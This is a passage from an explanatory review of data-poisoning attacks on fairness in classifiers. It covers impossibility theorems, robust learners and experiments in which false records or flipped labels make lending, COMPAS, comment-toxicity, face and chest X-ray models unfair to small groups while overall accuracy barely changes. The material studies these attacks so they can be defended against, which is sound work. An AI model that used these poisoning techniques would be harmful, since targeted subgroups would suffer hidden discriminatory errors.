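In this construction, the worse classifier has a gap of 1 at every corruption rate. A higher rate makes the better classifier fairer, because the adversary can then disguise a larger group of people whom the two classifiers treat differently. At α ≈ 15.3%, both classifiers are 91% accurate, but the better one approves 90% of each group and has no gap.

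Theorem 3 is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a little poison can ruin an otherwise fair system. At low corruption rates, the learner only misses a chance to improve a situation that was already bad. Theorem 4 is more worrying because the learner there could have had a gap of only 0.017.

### Why small groups suffer most

The adversary's budget is a share of the whole dataset, so the adversary can mislead the learner about a fixed share of the whole population. In the example for Theorem 4, that share is 0.505% for each document, whatever the size of group 0. This is about a quarter of the qualified members of group 0 if P10 is 2%, and about half of them if P10 is 1%.

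The following table keeps α = 0.01 and P11 = 0.30 and changes only P10. Accuracy is about 99.5% in every row.

| Qualified share of group 0 (P10) | Gap of the fairer classifier | Gap of the less fair classifier | Excess unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 5% | 0.017 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| 2% | 0.017 | 0.253 | 0.236 |
| 1% | 0.017 | 0.505 | 0.488 |
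| 0.5% | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

In the last row, the less fair classifier refuses every qualified member of group 0. The theorem's formula has an upper limit because the adversary can't do more damage than that. With P10 = 2%, the adversary reaches this limit at a corruption rate of about 3.8%. At higher rates, it leaves some of the records it controls unchanged, an idea that goes back to Kearns and Li.

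The less fair classifier always has an equal opportunity gap of q/P10. Since q is also its risk, this gap equals R/P10, the largest that a classifier with risk R can have.

The factor 1 − P10/P11 in Theorem 4 reduces the guaranteed excess if the groups have similar numbers of qualified people. If P10 = P11, the factor is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any excess, because refusing the same number of people does equal harm in either group. Konstantinov and Lampert believe the factor comes from their proof method rather than the problem itself, but they have no construction that avoids it.

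Group size has a similar effect in Theorem 3. At α = 0.05, the excess is about 0.11 if the two groups are equally large, 0.29 if P0 is 10%, and 0.55 if P0 is 5%. If P0 is 2%, the excess reaches its maximum of 1.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that false records also distort measurements more in a small group. By the paper's bound, an adversary with α = 0.01 can shift the measured approval rate of a group's qualified members by up to 34 percentage points if those members make up 2% of the population, but by only 3.3 points if they make up 30%.

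### Theorems 1 and 2: losing accuracy as well

In Theorems 3 and 4, everyone who sends a tax return or a letter repays. In Theorems 1 and 2, members of group 0 who send one of these documents still repay, but members of group 1 who send the other default. The adversary reverses both the group and the outcome in its false records. One classifier is then right about both documents and the other is wrong about both.

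Theorem 1 concerns demographic parity. With probability at least one half, the learner's classifier is worse than the better one in two ways:

- its risk is higher by at least min{ α/(1 − α), 2P0P1 }, and
- its demographic parity gap is larger by at least min{ α/(2P0P1(1 − α)), 1 }.

Theorem 2 does the same for equal opportunity:

- the risk is higher by at least min{ α/(1 − α), 2P10, 2(1 − P10 − P11) }, and
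- the equal opportunity gap is larger by at least min{ α/(2(1 − α)P10), 1, (1 − P10 − P11)/P10 }.

The terms with 1 − P10 − P11 appear because this construction needs some people who default, and 1 − P10 − P11 is their share of the population.

The next table compares the four theorems on the numbers used above.

| Theorem | Fairness measure | Better classifier: accuracy and gap | Worse classifier: accuracy and gap |
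|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (P0 = 0.1, α = 0.05) | Demographic parity | 100%, 0.71 | 94.7%, 1.00 |
| 3 (P0 = 0.1, α = 0.05) | Demographic parity | 97.4%, 0.71 | 97.4%, 1.00 |
| 2 (P10 = 0.02, P11 = 0.30, α = 0.01) | Equal opportunity | 100%, 0 | 99.0%, 0.25 |
| 4 (P10 = 0.02, P11 = 0.30, α = 0.01) | Equal opportunity | 99.5%, 0.017 | 99.5%, 0.25 |

Kearns and Li had already proved the loss of accuracy in Theorem 1 for almost any hypothesis space. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that, for some hypothesis spaces, the adversary can force a loss of fairness at the same time.

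A bank has some chance of noticing the attack described in the first two theorems. If it knows that about 100% accuracy is achievable, a reliable test showing 94.7% would give it a reason to investigate. In Theorems 3 and 4, even a test on perfectly clean data gives both classifiers the same accuracy.

### The order of "every" and "some"

According to each theorem, there is a hypothesis space in which every learner will probably do badly for some choice of population and adversary. The learner's designer may know the hypothesis space and choose the best possible method for it, but must choose before knowing the population. The proof then uses a population and adversary that this method handles badly.

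A real attacker can't choose the population. Suppose a bank's method always returns h0 when the data favour neither classifier. If the bank is in World 1, the attack described here succeeds every time, but if it is in World 0, the same kind of attack leaves it with the fairer classifier. The theorems show that no method can guarantee a nearly fair classifier for all populations and all hypothesis spaces. They don't show that every dataset is vulnerable, or that an attack on a particular bank would work. Someone judging a finished model therefore can't rely on the training method to guarantee that the model is fair, though it may still be.

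The probability is one half because the construction has only two worlds. A learner that picks h0 or h1 by tossing a coin is wrong exactly half the time in each world, so this construction can't give a higher probability. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that a finer analysis might, but one half already rules out a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The most accurate classifier in a hypothesis space can still make avoidable errors. In the example for Theorem 4, a classifier that accepted both documents would make no errors and have no equal opportunity gap. The poisoned data would still support this classifier, since every record with either document has the outcome "repaid". The attack works only because the bank's hypothesis space doesn't contain it. Fairness is also easy to achieve in some hypothesis spaces, such as those with a rule that approves everybody.

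Blum and colleagues stress this limitation, describing the hypothesis space in the proofs as synthetic and noting that the results concern learners that must return one of its members. They avoid some of the negative results by also allowing classifiers that decide partly at random. In the example for Theorem 4, a bank could toss a coin for each applicant who has a tax return or a letter. Its equal opportunity gap would be about 0.12 in both worlds, with the same average accuracy. That gap is less than half the worst case of 0.25, but still far above 0.017.

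A further assumption is that the learner has only one dataset of unknown quality, as Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) note in *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, a shorter version of their paper. In the example for Theorem 4, one verified record of an applicant with either document would show which world the bank is in. These applicants make up about 1% of the population, so a random sample of 300 verified records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

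## Choose a learning method that limits the damage

A bank that has to train on doubtful records can still choose a method with a provable limit on the worst-case damage. Konstantinov and Lampert analyse two such methods. Both rely on the fact that false records make up only a share α of the data, so they can shift the fairness gap in the training data away from the true gap only by a limited amount.

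### Two learners and their guarantees

The first learner gives each classifier a score,

training risk + λ × training gap

and returns the classifier with the lowest one. The training risk and training gap are the error rate and the fairness gap on the poisoned data. The weight λ expresses how much accuracy the bank would give up for fairness. With λ = 1, it would accept one more percentage point of error to narrow the gap by one point.

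The second learner, which they call component-wise, makes two lists. One holds every classifier whose training risk is close to the lowest, and the other holds every classifier whose training gap is close to the smallest. The learner returns any classifier that appears on both lists, or an arbitrary one if none does. "Close" means within 3α for the risk and within 2Δ for the gap, plus an allowance for chance that shrinks as the dataset grows. For demographic parity,

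Δ = 2α / (P0/3 + α)

and for equal opportunity, P10 replaces P0. Δ is Konstantinov and Lampert's limit on how far the adversary can move a training gap. To set the tolerances, the bank needs values for α and the group share. They suggest estimating these by having a trusted authority check a small random part of the data, or by running an extra survey.

The guarantees below hold with high probability and leave out the allowance for chance.

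| Theorems | Learner | Extra assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (demographic parity), 6 (equal opportunity) | Weighted score | None | True score within 3α + 2λΔ of the best possible |
| 7 (demographic parity), 8 (equal opportunity) | Component-wise | One classifier has both the lowest risk and the smallest gap | Risk within 6α of the lowest, gap within 4Δ of the smallest |
| 9 (equal opportunity) | A variant of the component-wise learner | One classifier makes no errors, and the hypothesis space is finite | Risk only slightly above 3α, gap only slightly above 2Δ |

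Theorems 5 to 8 cover every population, every malicious adversary and every hypothesis space of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a set of classifiers can fit data. Theorem 9 needs fewer records. If α falls to a tenth of its previous value, the bank needs about ten times as many records to benefit fully from the drop under Theorem 9, compared with a hundred times as many under the other theorems.

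These guarantees are consistent with the impossibility results. In the example for Theorem 4, both classifiers have a training risk of 1% and a training gap of 0.185, so each is on both lists and the component-wise learner may return either.

### What "tight up to constants" means in numbers

Konstantinov and Lampert describe their guarantees as tight up to constant factors. When α is small, the unfairness an adversary can force and the unfairness the learners allow are both proportional to α/P0, but the two constants can differ widely.

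If α = 0.01 and P0 = 0.1, then by Theorem 3 an adversary can force an excess demographic parity gap of about 0.06. Δ is 0.02/0.0433, or about 0.46, so the component-wise learner guarantees an excess of no more than 4Δ, or about 1.85. No gap can exceed 1, so this guarantee doesn't limit the gap.

Much of the slack is in Δ. The bound of Blum and colleagues mentioned earlier is sharper. It limits the shift in the measured approval rate of a group with share P0 to

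s = α / ((1 − α)P0 + α)

Here s = 0.01/0.109, or 9.2 percentage points. The shift is this large only if the classifier really approves everybody or nobody in the smaller group, and the adversary uses every false record to invent a member of that group who gets the opposite decision. If the classifier approves half of the group, the largest possible shift is half of s. Replacing Δ with s in the component-wise learner lowers its guarantee to 4s = 0.37. Neither paper includes this calculation, which assumes a dataset large enough for chance to be negligible.

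The table shows the excess demographic parity gap in percentage points for P0 = 10%.

| Corruption rate (α) | An adversary can force (Theorem 3) | Limit under Theorem 7 (4Δ) | Limit with the sharper bound (4s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | None | None |
| 1% | 5.6 | None | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.56 | 23 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Theorem 7's limit is below 100 points only if α is less than P0/21, which is 0.48% in this case. For equal opportunity with P10 = 2%, α would have to be below 0.1%.

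The sharper bound also means that, in a large dataset, a classifier's true gap differs from its training gap by at most s. An adversary therefore can't make the less fair of two classifiers look fairer if their true gaps differ by more than 2s. At α = 1% and P0 = 10%, 2s is about 18 points.

Suppose the two documents in the example for Theorem 3 each came from 5% of the population. The bank would still be unsure which group sends tax returns, but the adversary could no longer hide it. In World 0, the true gaps are 0.44 for h0 and 1 for h1. If the adversary turns 100 of 10,000 records into letter applicants from group 0, the training gaps become 0.49 and 0.91. The weighted learner picks h0 at any λ above about 0.024. The component-wise learner, with its published tolerance of 2Δ = 0.92, could still return h1. A bank that wants protection in ordinary cases as well as a worst-case guarantee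 should therefore prefer the smallest training gap instead of accepting any gap within the tolerance.

### How much depends on the available classifiers

In the impossibility proofs, the learner can choose between only two classifiers. Adding a third that accepts both documents solved the problem in the example for Theorem 4, and it also helps in the other three examples. Konstantinov and Lampert don't calculate its effect, but it follows directly from their populations.

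| Theorem | Excess gap with the two original classifiers | Excess gap if the bank accepts both documents | Excess risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (P0 = 0.1, α = 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 5.3 and 2.6 points |
| 2 (P10 = 0.02, α = 0.01) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 and 0.5 points |
| 3 (P0 = 0.1, α = 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 (P10 = 0.02, P11 = 0.30, α = 0.01) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The weighted learner would select this classifier in every example, for any positive λ. The classifier makes no errors on the poisoned data for Theorems 3 and 4. On the poisoned data for Theorems 1 and 2, it ties with the other classifiers on training risk but has the smallest training gap.

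So a bank should be suspicious of a hypothesis space that forces a choice between two similar kinds of applicant. Software that can read only one of two equally good documents gives an adversary a weakness to exploit. However, the table assumes that the adversary keeps using its original attack, and the adversary might find a better one against the larger set of classifiers.

Theorems 3 and 4 also require at least two classifiers that share the lowest risk but have different fairness gaps. If only one classifier has the lowest risk, an attack that makes the learner return a different one also reduces accuracy at least slightly.

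Exact ties are probably rare in real data, but breaking the tie does little to protect the smaller group. Suppose that in the example for Theorem 4, tax returns come from 0.51% of the population and letters from 0.50%. Accepting tax returns is then more accurate in both worlds, by 0.01 percentage points. A learner that always picks the most accurate classifier chooses h0, whose equal opportunity gap in World 1 is still 0.25. The alternative has a gap of 0.017 there, but the bank can't tell from the poisoned data which world it is in. Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy but different gaps are common, so the problem can arise without an exact tie.

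### Adversaries who change only the recorded group

A richer hypothesis space doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) study an adversary who chooses which records to alter but can change only the group listed in each. They measure fairness by dividing the lowest group approval rate by the highest, so 1 means equal rates and 0.8 meets the four-fifths rule.

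The impossibility results apply to any hypothesis space that is rich enough. For three kinds of application, each of which can come from either group, the space must contain a classifier for every way of approving some of the six combinations and refusing the rest. Common choices such as decision trees meet this condition. If the target ratio is 0.8, then for any positive α, no learner using such a space can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an error within 50 percentage points of the best fair classifier's.

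The result shows that no learner can guarantee even modest levels of both accuracy and fairness, whereas Theorems 3 and 4 show that accuracy stays intact while fairness suffers. The hard cases arise when the best fair classifier approves very few people from some group, so that a handful of altered records can completely change that group's measured approval rate.

Celis and colleagues therefore assume that the best fair classifier approves a minimum number of people from each group, equal to a share m of the whole population. For instance, m is 0.1 if the smaller group makes up 20% of the population and the classifier approves half of it. Their learner then minimises training error under two conditions:

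- the ratio in the training data is at least a slightly relaxed version of the target, and
- in each recorded group, the classifier approves a number of people equal to at least about m − α of all records.

The second condition excludes classifiers whose measured fairness an adversary could easily distort. If a classifier approves 1,000 people in the smaller group, reassigning 100 records changes that number by at most a tenth. If it approves only 20, reassigning 100 records could raise the number to 120, six times the original.

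With enough data, the learner's error is within about 2α of the best fair classifier's, and its true ratio falls short of the target τ by at most about

8ατ / (m − 2α)

With m = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the possible shortfall at α = 1% is 0.8, so the method again guarantees nothing about the true ratio. At α = 0.1% the shortfall is at most about 0.065, so the true ratio is at least 0.73. Celis and colleagues extend the guarantee to adversaries who can completely rewrite the records they choose, so it covers more than false group labels.

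They also call their result nearly tight, but here too the constants matter. For a target of 1, with α = 1% and m = 0.1, their lower bound shows that no learner can guarantee a shortfall below roughly 0.006 unless it accepts an error about 25 points above the best. Their upper bound for the same case is 1. In experiments on COMPAS and Adult with linear classifiers, the method did better than these worst cases suggest, producing fairer classifiers than training for accuracy alone, with a small loss of accuracy.

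### Randomised decisions

Blum and colleagues build their randomised classifiers from an ordinary classifier h and two probabilities, p and q. With probability 1 − p, the bank follows h. Otherwise it ignores the application and approves the applicant with probability q. Both probabilities can differ between groups, so the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides. Konstantinov and Lampert don't assume the bank has this information.

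Suppose the best classifier that satisfies demographic parity approves half of each group, with P0 = 10% and α = 1%. The adversary adds fake applicants from the smaller group whom this classifier refuses. The group's approval rate in the training data falls from 50% to 45.4%, so the classifier appears unfair.

A learner limited to the original hypothesis space might have to give up this classifier. If the only other classifier that looks fair rejects everyone, the bank could lose much of its accuracy because of a small amount of poisoned data.

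With randomisation, the learner can keep the classifier and approve a random 8.4% of the smaller group regardless of their applications. This brings the measured rate back to 50% and changes the decision for only 0.42% of the population, so accuracy falls by at most 0.42 percentage points.

Blum and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds 2α/(1 − α), about 2 points here, whatever the group sizes. An adversary can shift the measured rate further in a smaller group, but the correction then affects fewer people. No learner can do better than a loss proportional to α, even without a fairness constraint.

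This guarantee limits the accuracy lost under a fairness constraint, not the excess unfairness at a fixed accuracy, which Theorems 3 and 4 address. Moreover, the constraint applies to the poisoned data. In the example, the smaller group's true approval rate rises to 54.2%, so the classifier that has no gap in training has a true gap of 4.2 points. The shift bound s still helps, because it limits the true gap of any such classifier to 9.2 points.

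Enforcing equal opportunity loses more accuracy. Suppose the smaller group again makes up 10% of the population, half of each group would repay, and some classifier makes no errors. Of 10,000 training records, about 495 are genuine records of people in the smaller group who would repay. Another 100 come from the adversary and look exactly like records of the group's defaulters, except that the outcome is "repaid".

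The perfect classifier refuses these 100, so it appears to approve only 83% of the smaller group's qualified members and all of the larger group's. A learner can equalise the two rates in the training data by approving the smaller group's defaulters, which makes 5% of all decisions wrong, or by refusing about 17% of the larger group's qualified members, which makes 7.6% wrong. Mixing the two also makes at least 5% wrong, so 1% of false records lowers accuracy by at least 5 points.

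In this construction the smaller group's share is √α and the loss is about √α/2. Reducing α to 0.01% would only cut the loss to 0.5 points. Blum and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can always keep the loss on the order of √α if qualified people make up at least some fixed fraction of each group. If the smaller group's share is below about √α, the learner can adjust that group's decisions alone. If the share is larger, the adversary can't move the group's measured rate far.

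They apply the same analysis to other fairness constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | Accuracy lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Proportional to α |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities that match actual frequencies in each group | At most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among qualified people | Proportional to √α |
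| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among qualified people, and also among unqualified people | Constant |
| Predictive parity | An equal share of approved people who repay | Constant |
| Parity calibration | Calibration, and equal shares of each group at every predicted probability | Constant |

The loss of accuracy can stay constant as α shrinks if the smaller group shrinks too. Suppose that group makes up about a share α of the population. The adversary can then copy every record in it and give each copy the opposite outcome. No classifier can tell the group's qualified members from its unqualified ones in the poisoned data, so any classifier's measured approval rates for them are equal. Equalized odds then requires that same rate for both qualified and unqualified members of the larger group. If half of the larger group would repay, half of the decisions about it are wrong.

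Calibration avoids this loss because the learner can correct the predictions for each group separately. After the copying attack, the learner would predict a 50% chance of repaying for everyone in the smaller group. Overall accuracy would hardly change because the group is small, but the model would be useless for that group. A small loss of accuracy in this table is therefore no evidence that the smaller group is safe.

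Randomisation also helps a learner that has no fairness goal. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that it can halve the error a malicious adversary can force, which is otherwise α/(1 − α). At α = 5%, this error falls from 5.3% to 2.6%. In the earlier example of applicants with income from abroad, a coin toss for each applicant is wrong only half the time in either world.

Earlier methods reached this limit only with more records than there are possible inputs. Blanc's learner needs far fewer. It randomises among majority votes, each taken by at most seven classifiers from the hypothesis space. Randomising among single classifiers isn't always enough. Blanc also shows that a fixed rule can do about as well if no single input is common, so a bank whose applications all differ might not need to randomise its decisions. But the theorem limits only the total number of errors,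 and they could all fall on one group.

### Confining the damage to the group with false records

In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) aim for a different guarantee, that false records about one group should not affect the predictions for another. Ordinary training can fail badly at this. Suppose a learner can only approve everybody or refuse everybody, and about half of the applicants repay. Changing a few recorded outcomes in one group can change the majority outcome and so reverse the decision for every group, while accuracy stays near 50%.

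One remedy adjusts the output of any learner until the average predicted probability in each group is close to that group's average outcome in the training data, a property called multiaccuracy. A group's average prediction then depends almost entirely on the records in that group. In tests on US census records, several standard models were vulnerable to simple attacks that changed labels or added records, and the adjustment protected them without reducing accuracy. If there are only a few groups and they don't overlap, training a separate model for each would also work, but each model would learn from less data.

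The guarantee is most useful against a supplier whose bad records concern only some of the population. It is much weaker against an adversary who can assign every false record to the smaller group. With P0 = 10% and α = 1%, the bound of Hu and colleagues allows that group's average prediction to shift by about 20 percentage points. The guarantee applies to averages over the whole group, so it doesn't limit the equal opportunity gap. It also requires that the groups be identifiable from the learner's inputs.

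Some practical methods are designed to help small groups when the data doesn't record who belongs to them. They give more weight in training to records that seem to come from a minority. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that these methods can't distinguish genuine minority records from poisoned ones. In one case, the extra weight raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

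Defences that delete suspicious records had the opposite problem, because they removed genuine minority records along with the poison. In one case this reduced the measure of group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. *Fairis* identifies a related weakness in collaborative training, where a rule that combines participants' models to improve fairness gives a dishonest participant another way to manipulate the result.

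## Judge how well known attacks keep accuracy intact

For their impossibility proofs, Konstantinov and Lampert chose populations and classifiers that let an adversary damage fairness without changing accuracy at all. In experiments with real datasets and common kinds of model, attackers could sometimes widen a fairness gap with little loss of accuracy. But when they produced an extreme gap between large groups, accuracy usually fell so far that a routine test would reveal a problem. Attackers could more easily harm small groups unnoticed, as long as the groups were large enough for the model to learn something specific about them.

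All the models in these experiments learned without a fairness constraint. Many of the attackers also controlled far more of the data than the 1% or 5% in the earlier examples.

### The first attacks

Solans and colleagues used a program to adjust false records in small steps, each chosen to make the trained model favour one group more. They tested this on 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS records of 6,167 people. In the main COMPAS experiment, the false records amounted to between 5% and 30% of the data. The model became more unfair as their number grew. Accuracy also fell, but Solans and colleagues call the drop modest.

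The results depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker with full access to the model and its training data got consistent results. An attacker with only similar data had to prepare the attack on a substitute model. Above about 20% poison, this second attacker's results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack.

The attack's effect also depended on the kind of model. Solans and colleagues designed the attack against logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The attack also worked well against naive Bayes and support vector machines, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

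On the invented data, the added unfairness came mainly from wrongful approvals in the favoured group, while wrongful refusals in the other group became rarer. The equal opportunity gap doesn't count wrongful approvals, so a tester who relied on it alone could have missed much of the harm. On COMPAS, the attack increased both kinds of error.

Mehrabi and colleagues then developed two more attacks. In the anchoring attack, false records resemble real people from each group but carry the opposite outcome, which pulls the model's decisions about similar people towards that outcome. In the influence attack, a program adjusts false records to strengthen the statistical link between group and decision. A weight in the program sets how much the attack targets fairness and how much it targets accuracy.

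Mehrabi and colleagues tested the influence attack and the anchoring attack on German Credit, COMPAS and a survey dataset for predicting whether someone has ever used cocaine, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack widened the gaps between genders most. They say the anchoring attack would suit adversaries who want to profit from biased decisions without being noticed, because it harms accuracy only subtly, though they accept that it could do more harm.

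Both teams also ran an attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and it affected fairness much less than their own attacks did. Damage to fairness therefore depends on which records are false and in what way, not just on whether the data is bad.

### Chan and Tong's claim and their results

In Chan and Tong's false records, members of the favoured group always have the favourable outcome, and members of the other group always have the unfavourable one. The model then learns to predict the outcome from group. It can do this easily because it receives each person's group as an input, unlike the classifiers in Konstantinov and Lampert's proofs.

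Naive Bayes is a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence. Chan and Tong prove that enough false records of a suitable kind will make it decide by group alone. Their proof gives no upper limit on the number of records needed and doesn't show that the model will stay accurate.

In their abstract, they describe injecting a small fraction of false records, often with a "comparable or only slightly worse impact on accuracy" than earlier attacks. But in their main results table, the attacker adds as many false records as there are clean ones (α = 50%). The next table shows how accuracy and the equalized odds gap changed in that setting under Chan and Tong's attack and a version of the anchoring attack. For the anchoring version, they generated 100 poisoned datasets and kept the one that gave the most accurate model.

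| Dataset | Model | Chan and Tong's attack: accuracy (points) | Chan and Tong's attack: gap | Anchoring attack: accuracy (points) | Anchoring attack: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +0.453 | −3.0 | +0.154 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | −23.5 | +0.828 | +2.5 | −0.018 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | −21.5 | +0.765 | −1.5 | −0.058 |
| German Credit | Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +0.324 | −0.5 | −0.116 |
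| Drug use | Naive Bayes | −40.5 | +0.825 | −3.1 | +0.200 |
| Drug use | Logistic regression | −24.4 | +0.834 | −5.7 | +0.251 |
| Drug use | Decision tree | −20.5 | +0.729 | −5.7 | −0.003 |
| Drug use | Nearest neighbours | −24.9 | +0.749 | −7.0 | +0.073 |
| COMPAS | Naive Bayes | −41.9 | +0.775 | −1.5 | +0.132 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | −28.1 | +0.770 | −0.3 | +0.336 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | −30.6 | +0.775 | −1.3 | −0.050 |
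| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | −4.4 | +0.159 | −5.3 | +0.034 |

Chan and Tong's attack reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 percentage points, 27 on average. In eleven of the twelve cases the loss was at least 18 points. Few institutions would use such a model, even if they never checked its fairness. The paper acknowledges that the method generally reduces accuracy more than the others do.

The exception is COMPAS with the nearest-neighbours model, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases. There, Chan and Tong's attack widened the gap more than the anchoring attack did and lowered accuracy slightly less.

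Part of the explanation is the score Chan and Tong use to choose among their candidate datasets. It weighs the relative change in unfairness against the relative change in accuracy. If the fairness gaps grow from 0.2 to 1, that counts as a 400% rise, while a fall in accuracy from 65% to 51% counts as a loss of only about 22%. With the weights used for the table, a 1% loss of accuracy cancels a 1% rise in unfairness, so the score strongly favours the more unfair dataset. Chan and Tong found that putting more weight on accuracy leads to more accurate models, so an attacker who cared more about secrecy could do that.

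The older anchoring attack gives much better evidence that a poisoned model can stay accurate. On COMPAS with logistic regression, it increased the equalized odds gap by 0.34 and the demographic parity gap by 0.16, but lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points, too little for anyone checking only accuracy to notice.

But this was the attack's best result. In five of the twelve cases, both gaps narrowed, so it made the model fairer. It failed on all three decision trees, which fits the weak effect Solans and colleagues found on that kind of model. On average over all twelve cases, the attack lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and widened the equalized odds gap by only 0.08.

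The loss of 0.3 points is also uncertain. The COMPAS test set has about 1,440 records, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that is right 65% of the time. Chan and Tong describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test set both to pick the most accurate of the 100 datasets and to measure its accuracy, the loss on new cases would probably be somewhat larger. The German Credit result is even noisier because its test set has 200 records, so the apparent gain of 2.5 points is a difference of five people.

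### Why complete unfairness is expensive

The most unfair classifier possible, by either demographic parity or equalized odds, approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. It is wrong about every unqualified member of the favoured group and every qualified member of the other.

On Chan and Tong's COMPAS training data, a classifier that decides by group alone is right 51% of the time. The favoured group has 1,095 people, of whom 717 have the favourable outcome. The other group has 4,676 people, of whom 2,460 do. Approving everyone in the favoured group and rejecting everyone in the other is right about 717 and 2,216 people respectively, or 2,933 out of 5,771. Approving everybody would be right 55% of the time and perfectly fair by both measures.

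The same calculation gives 61.5% for German Credit and 58.9% for the drug use data. A completely unfair model can stay accurate only if group membership almost determines the outcome, and in these datasets it is a weak predictor.

Poisoning can create a moderate fairness gap without reducing accuracy. Of every 1,000 people in the COMPAS data, about 124 are qualified members of the favoured group and about 66 are unqualified members. Suppose a clean model treats the two groups alike, and a poisoned one approves 22 more of the qualified members and 22 more of the unqualified ones. The 22 new errors cancel the 22 corrected ones, so accuracy stays the same. But the approval rate among the group's unqualified members rises by about 33 percentage points, which widens the equalized odds gap.

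An attacker soon runs out of such cheap changes and has to reverse clearer cases, which cost more accuracy. The results for logistic regression on COMPAS follow this pattern:

- The most accurate version of the anchoring attack widened the equalized odds gap by 0.34 for 0.3 points of accuracy.
- The most unfair version widened it by 0.67 for 13.4 points.
- Chan and Tong's attack widened it by 0.77 for 28.1 points.

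So creating the first third of the possible gap lowered accuracy almost not at all, the next third lowered it by about 13 points, and the last tenth lowered it by another 15.

The exact size of the COMPAS losses that Chan and Tong report is doubtful. With naive Bayes, accuracy fell by 41.9 points and the demographic parity gap grew by 0.78, so the poisoned model must have decided largely by group. If it ended at 51% accuracy, the clean model must have started at about 93%, but the plots of Solans and colleagues show roughly 65% on COMPAS. Chan and Tong's table leaves out the starting values, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

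Chan and Tong's choice of target also made their attack reduce accuracy more. On German Credit and COMPAS, they put the larger group at a disadvantage. Refusing every qualified member of the larger COMPAS group makes 43% of all decisions wrong, compared with only 12% for the smaller group. Their experiment is therefore a weak test of whether an attacker could harm a minority without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

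### Faces, comments and small subgroups

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) targeted much smaller groups in *Fragile Giants*. In 1,626 experiments, they reversed the training labels of some members of one subgroup and measured how far accuracy fell within it. They used the Adult, CivilComments and CelebA datasets. The CivilComments models predicted whether an internet comment was toxic. The CelebA models predicted gender from photographs of celebrities' faces, and the subgroups differed in features such as age, skin tone and hair colour.

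Gupta and colleagues also use α, but for the ratio of altered to unaltered records within the subgroup. At their α of 2, two thirds of the subgroup's labels are false. If the subgroup makes up 3% of the dataset, the attacker has altered only 2% of all records.

At that level, accuracy within a subgroup of this size fell by up to 80 percentage points on Adult, about 35 on CivilComments and about 25 on CelebA, each with the largest model. If decisions about everyone else stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.4, 1.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. A lender that accepts an alternative model within one or two points of the original might accept the last two.

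Larger models were more vulnerable. With two thirds of the subgroup's labels reversed, the largest models lost 89% more accuracy within the subgroup than the smallest ones on Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A small model has to treat similar people alike, so correct labels from neighbouring groups limit the damage. A large model can learn a separate pattern for each subgroup, and false labels can then change that pattern without affecting anyone else. This would also explain why the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

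One subgroup was 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhism. After poisoning, a very small language model's accuracy on these comments fell by 2 points, while a medium-sized model's accuracy fell by 82. The medium-sized model had learned to label most of them toxic.

Even with strong poisoning, the smallest subgroups lost an average of only 4 points of accuracy on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such attacks don't work on groups this small, because the model doesn't apply what it learned from the false labels to the rest of the group.

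This is compatible with Konstantinov and Lampert's finding that small groups are the easiest to harm, because the attackers have different powers. In the proofs, the adversary can invent new members of a small group, whereas in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can only change the labels of people already in the data, so the attack is small when the group is small. The experiments don't show that small groups are safe from someone who can fabricate records.

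An attacker can also intervene one step earlier. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (2024) studies organisations that share an image generator instead of their photographs. A dishonest supplier can distort the generator's training data so that face classifiers others train on the generated images become unfair.

### Medical images

In medicine, an attacker could harm a group of patients by making a model miss their illnesses. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 18,500 chest X-rays to recognise signs of pneumonia. In each experiment, they chose one group by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's positive training labels to "no finding". They left the test labels unchanged.

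When Kulkarni and colleagues falsified three quarters of the positive labels for women or for patients aged 0 to 20, the models missed more diagnoses in the targeted group, but their overall performance showed no statistically significant change. Even within that group, the models' ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones, a common summary of performance, didn't change significantly. The harm appeared only when the researchers applied a cut-off and counted the patients the models missed.

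The attack on the youngest patients needed few false labels, because these patients supplied 6% of the training images and the attacker changed only their positive labels. α was therefore below 6%. For the attack on women, who supplied 44% of the images, α was below 44%.

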